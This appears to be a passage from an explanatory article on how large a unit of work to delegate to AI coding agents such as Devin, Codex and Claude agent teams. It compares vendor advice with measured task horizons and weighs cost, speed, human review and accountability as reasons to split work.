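| Date | Company and product | Recommended size |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Cognition, Devin | Less than 30 minutes |
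| August 2025 | OpenAI, Codex | About an hour, or a few hundred lines of code |
| September 2025 | Cognition, Devin for large companies | Less than 90 minutes |
| May 2026 | Cognition, Devin for large companies | Less than 90 minutes |
| May 2026 | Cognition, Devin in general | Three hours or less |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, Codex | About an hour, or a few hundred lines of code |
| July 2026 | Cognition, Devin in general | Three hours or less |

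The January 2025 figure comes from *When to use Devin ?* (2025), a developer's note that quotes Cognition's documentation. By May 2026, Cognition's *When to Use Devin* said that Devin could most likely do anything that would take the user three hours or less, and advised breaking longer tasks into smaller sessions. Cognition's *Introducing Devin* still gave the three-hour rule in July.

This sixfold increase is not a clean measurement of growth, because the older advice described tasks that suited Devin especially well, while the newer rule describes what it can usually manage. Over a similar period, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, METR's leading 50% horizon grew about twelvefold. At the prices in the running example, the formula's best size would have grown about sevenfold. That is close to the increase in Cognition's advice, but two figures from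 one company are far too few to confirm the formula.

OpenAI's advice didn't change. *Introducing Codex*, published at the product's launch in May 2025, reported that OpenAI's engineers mostly used Codex for repetitive, well-scoped tasks such as refactoring and renaming. At the time, OpenAI recommended tasks of about an hour and told users to expect the size to increase as models improved. Ten months later, its website still gave this advice in the same two sentences. An hour was a little under half of GPT-5's 50% horizon in August 2025 and a twelfth of Claude Opus 4.6's the following February. With the example's prices, the best size would have grown by a factor of about three and a half over those six months.

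The simplest explanation is that nobody updated the page. Another is that the companies want users to succeed most of the time, which would make the 80% horizon a better comparison. That horizon was 25 minutes for GPT-5 and a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, so by this measure OpenAI's advice was ambitious in 2025 and about right in early 2026.

The need for human review may also keep the recommended task size down. Cognition's *Best Practices*, its guide for large companies, recommends dividing work such as a code migration into many similar pieces, often one file each. Every piece needs its own test and a human review before anyone merges it. The 90-minute limit was the same one Cognition had given in September 2025.

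Keeping that limit can make sense even as the agent improves. With a constant hazard, a 90-minute unit fails 6.3% of the time at a 16-hour horizon and 0.6% of the time at a 160-hour horizon. In a migration of 1,000 files, with each file as one unit, failures would drop from 63 to about 6 or 7. Larger units would require fewer briefs, but a single file may still be the most convenient unit to test, review and undo separately.

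Other guides define a unit by what it produces. *Task Decomposition for Codex CLI*, an independent guide from April 2026, suggests one agent task for each change that someone would review as a single pull request. It warns against splitting a three-file change into nine sessions that take longer to coordinate than to do. For work that lasts several days, it recommends a written plan with milestones that the agent can test one at a time.

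Advice on Anthropic's agent teams is harder to compare with a horizon, because the suggested tasks could take a person anything from minutes to a day. *Agent teams best practices*, an independent guide from claudefa.st, recommends giving each agent five or six tasks with a clear output, such as a function, a test file or a review document. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* still described agent teams as experimental. A definition like "one pull request" doesn't need updating when horizons grow, but the amount of work in a unit can also grow without anyone deciding that it should.

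### Units in long autonomous projects

Reports of agents working for days usually give the length of the whole project, not of the units of work within it. For example, in early 2026, Anthropic had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler over two weeks. According to Morph's *Claude Code Agent Teams* (2026), the agents used about 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing to produce 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests.

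This comes to about 50 lines of finished code and $10 per session. Even if all 16 agents worked around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours. If a person would have needed 1,000 hours, which fits Cotra's estimate of weeks or months, each session did about half an hour of human work on average. That is far below the 12-hour horizon METR measured for Opus 4.6. Many sessions probably went into testing and repairs, so the average is only a rough guide to the size of a unit.

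The compiler shows that a project can be much longer than the agent's horizon if a program can easily check the work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found the same pattern inside AI companies. Agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, and did much worse on other work.

A long run can also produce a small unit of work. The 2025 report from OpenAI describes a Codex run of about 12 hours and an earlier one of seven. The seven-hour run changed roughly 500 lines, not much more than the "few hundred lines" OpenAI advises. The agent spent more than 200 turns improving the tests. Most of the extra time went into checking the change, which probably made it more reliable and certainly left less to read than seven hours of new code would have.

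Anthropic's web applications are a clearer case of units getting larger. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic divided a tool for making video games into 16 features and ten rounds of work. Before each round, the builder and the tester agreed on what would count as finished, which in one round meant 27 conditions. After each round, the tester tried the application and sent back anything that failed.

With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the rounds and moved the tester to the end. The new system built a music-production program in about four hours for $124, and the builder worked coherently for over two of those hours. The tester still found important gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't record anything.

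The delegated task had grown from one feature to a whole application in one model generation. The two versions built different applications, so the case doesn't show how much the removal changed quality or cost. Both versions kept the planner because without it the builder attempted less and produced an application with fewer features.

### Whether better agents make splitting unnecessary

Anthropic's experience supports the view that splitting is a temporary remedy for weak agents. *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that every scaffold contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared its context limit, so engineers cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a handoff note. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, so the resets added work without helping.

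The cost formula supports this conclusion as far as failures are concerned. An agent with a 1,600-hour horizon would fail a 40-hour unit less than 2% of the time, so cutting the unit in half would save almost nothing on failed work. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that using a team of agents tends to stop improving results once a single agent does well.

But teams may respond to better agents by attempting larger projects. With a 160-hour horizon and the example's prices, a 4,000-hour project would still need about 92 units. The number of units falls only if projects grow more slowly than the best unit size.

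Splitting can also save time. Suppose the 40-hour project has four independent parts and an agent does five hours of human work in one hour. With a 160-hour horizon, one agent would need about 9.5 hours on average, including retries, and the project would cost $595. Four agents working at once would finish in about 2.3 hours and cost $835. A team with a deadline might well pay the extra $240 to finish seven hours sooner, even though it doesn't need the smaller units for reliability.

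Anthropic and Cognition have built products for such work. Anthropic expects Claude to need many agents and many working environments at once. Cognition lets a coordinating Devin read the full records of the agents it manages and use them to improve how it next divides the work. These designs reflect what the companies expect customers to want, but they don't show that splitting the work this way is worthwhile.

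Another reason to delegate smaller units is that somebody has to answer for each result. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that it is already unclear who counts as an independent reviewer. The person who requested a change can review it independently if the agent is its author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent is only a tool. Independent review of agents' changes has become more common under the first interpretation and much rarer under the second.

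Work may still need to be divided for approval as agents improve. A bank may want one person to approve a change to its payment system and another to approve a change to its customer records, even if one agent could make both changes without a mistake. Each approver needs a separate result they can understand, but one agent can produce both results in the same context.

As horizons grow, preventing failure will probably become a weaker reason to split tasks, but the reasons based on checking, speed and responsibility will remain. How much splitting is still needed will depend on the project. A prototype with good automatic tests may soon need none, while a large migration may still be split into one task per file for years.

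### When to change the size

A manager doesn't need to recalculate the task size for every new model. Waiting through one doubling of the horizon adds little cost, but ignoring three or more doublings wastes a good deal of money. Suppose the team keeps using four 10-hour units while the horizon grows. At a 32-hour horizon, this plan costs $993, which is 7% more than the best plan. The gap grows to 20% at 64 hours and 40% at 160 hours.

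If the team switches to two 20-hour units one doubling early, when the true horizon is still 16 hours, the expected cost rises by 16%. Switching one doubling late raises it by less than half as much, not counting any failures that the checks miss.

Forecasts are a poor basis for changing the size of delegated tasks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By November, the headline figure was already about 40 hours. The next forecast could easily be too high, and a team that had committed to larger tasks in advance would then have to split them again.

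METR also warns that it may take some time to measure a new model and may skip some releases. Kinniment and colleagues report in the title of their November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The delegating team's own log becomes more important as horizons lengthen, although it gains entries more slowly when tasks are longer.

When a new model arrives, the team can try a few units of twice the usual length and check them as carefully as before. Changing the checks at the same time would make the results hard to interpret. Anthropic had this problem when its engineer first simplified the scaffold by cutting many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better.
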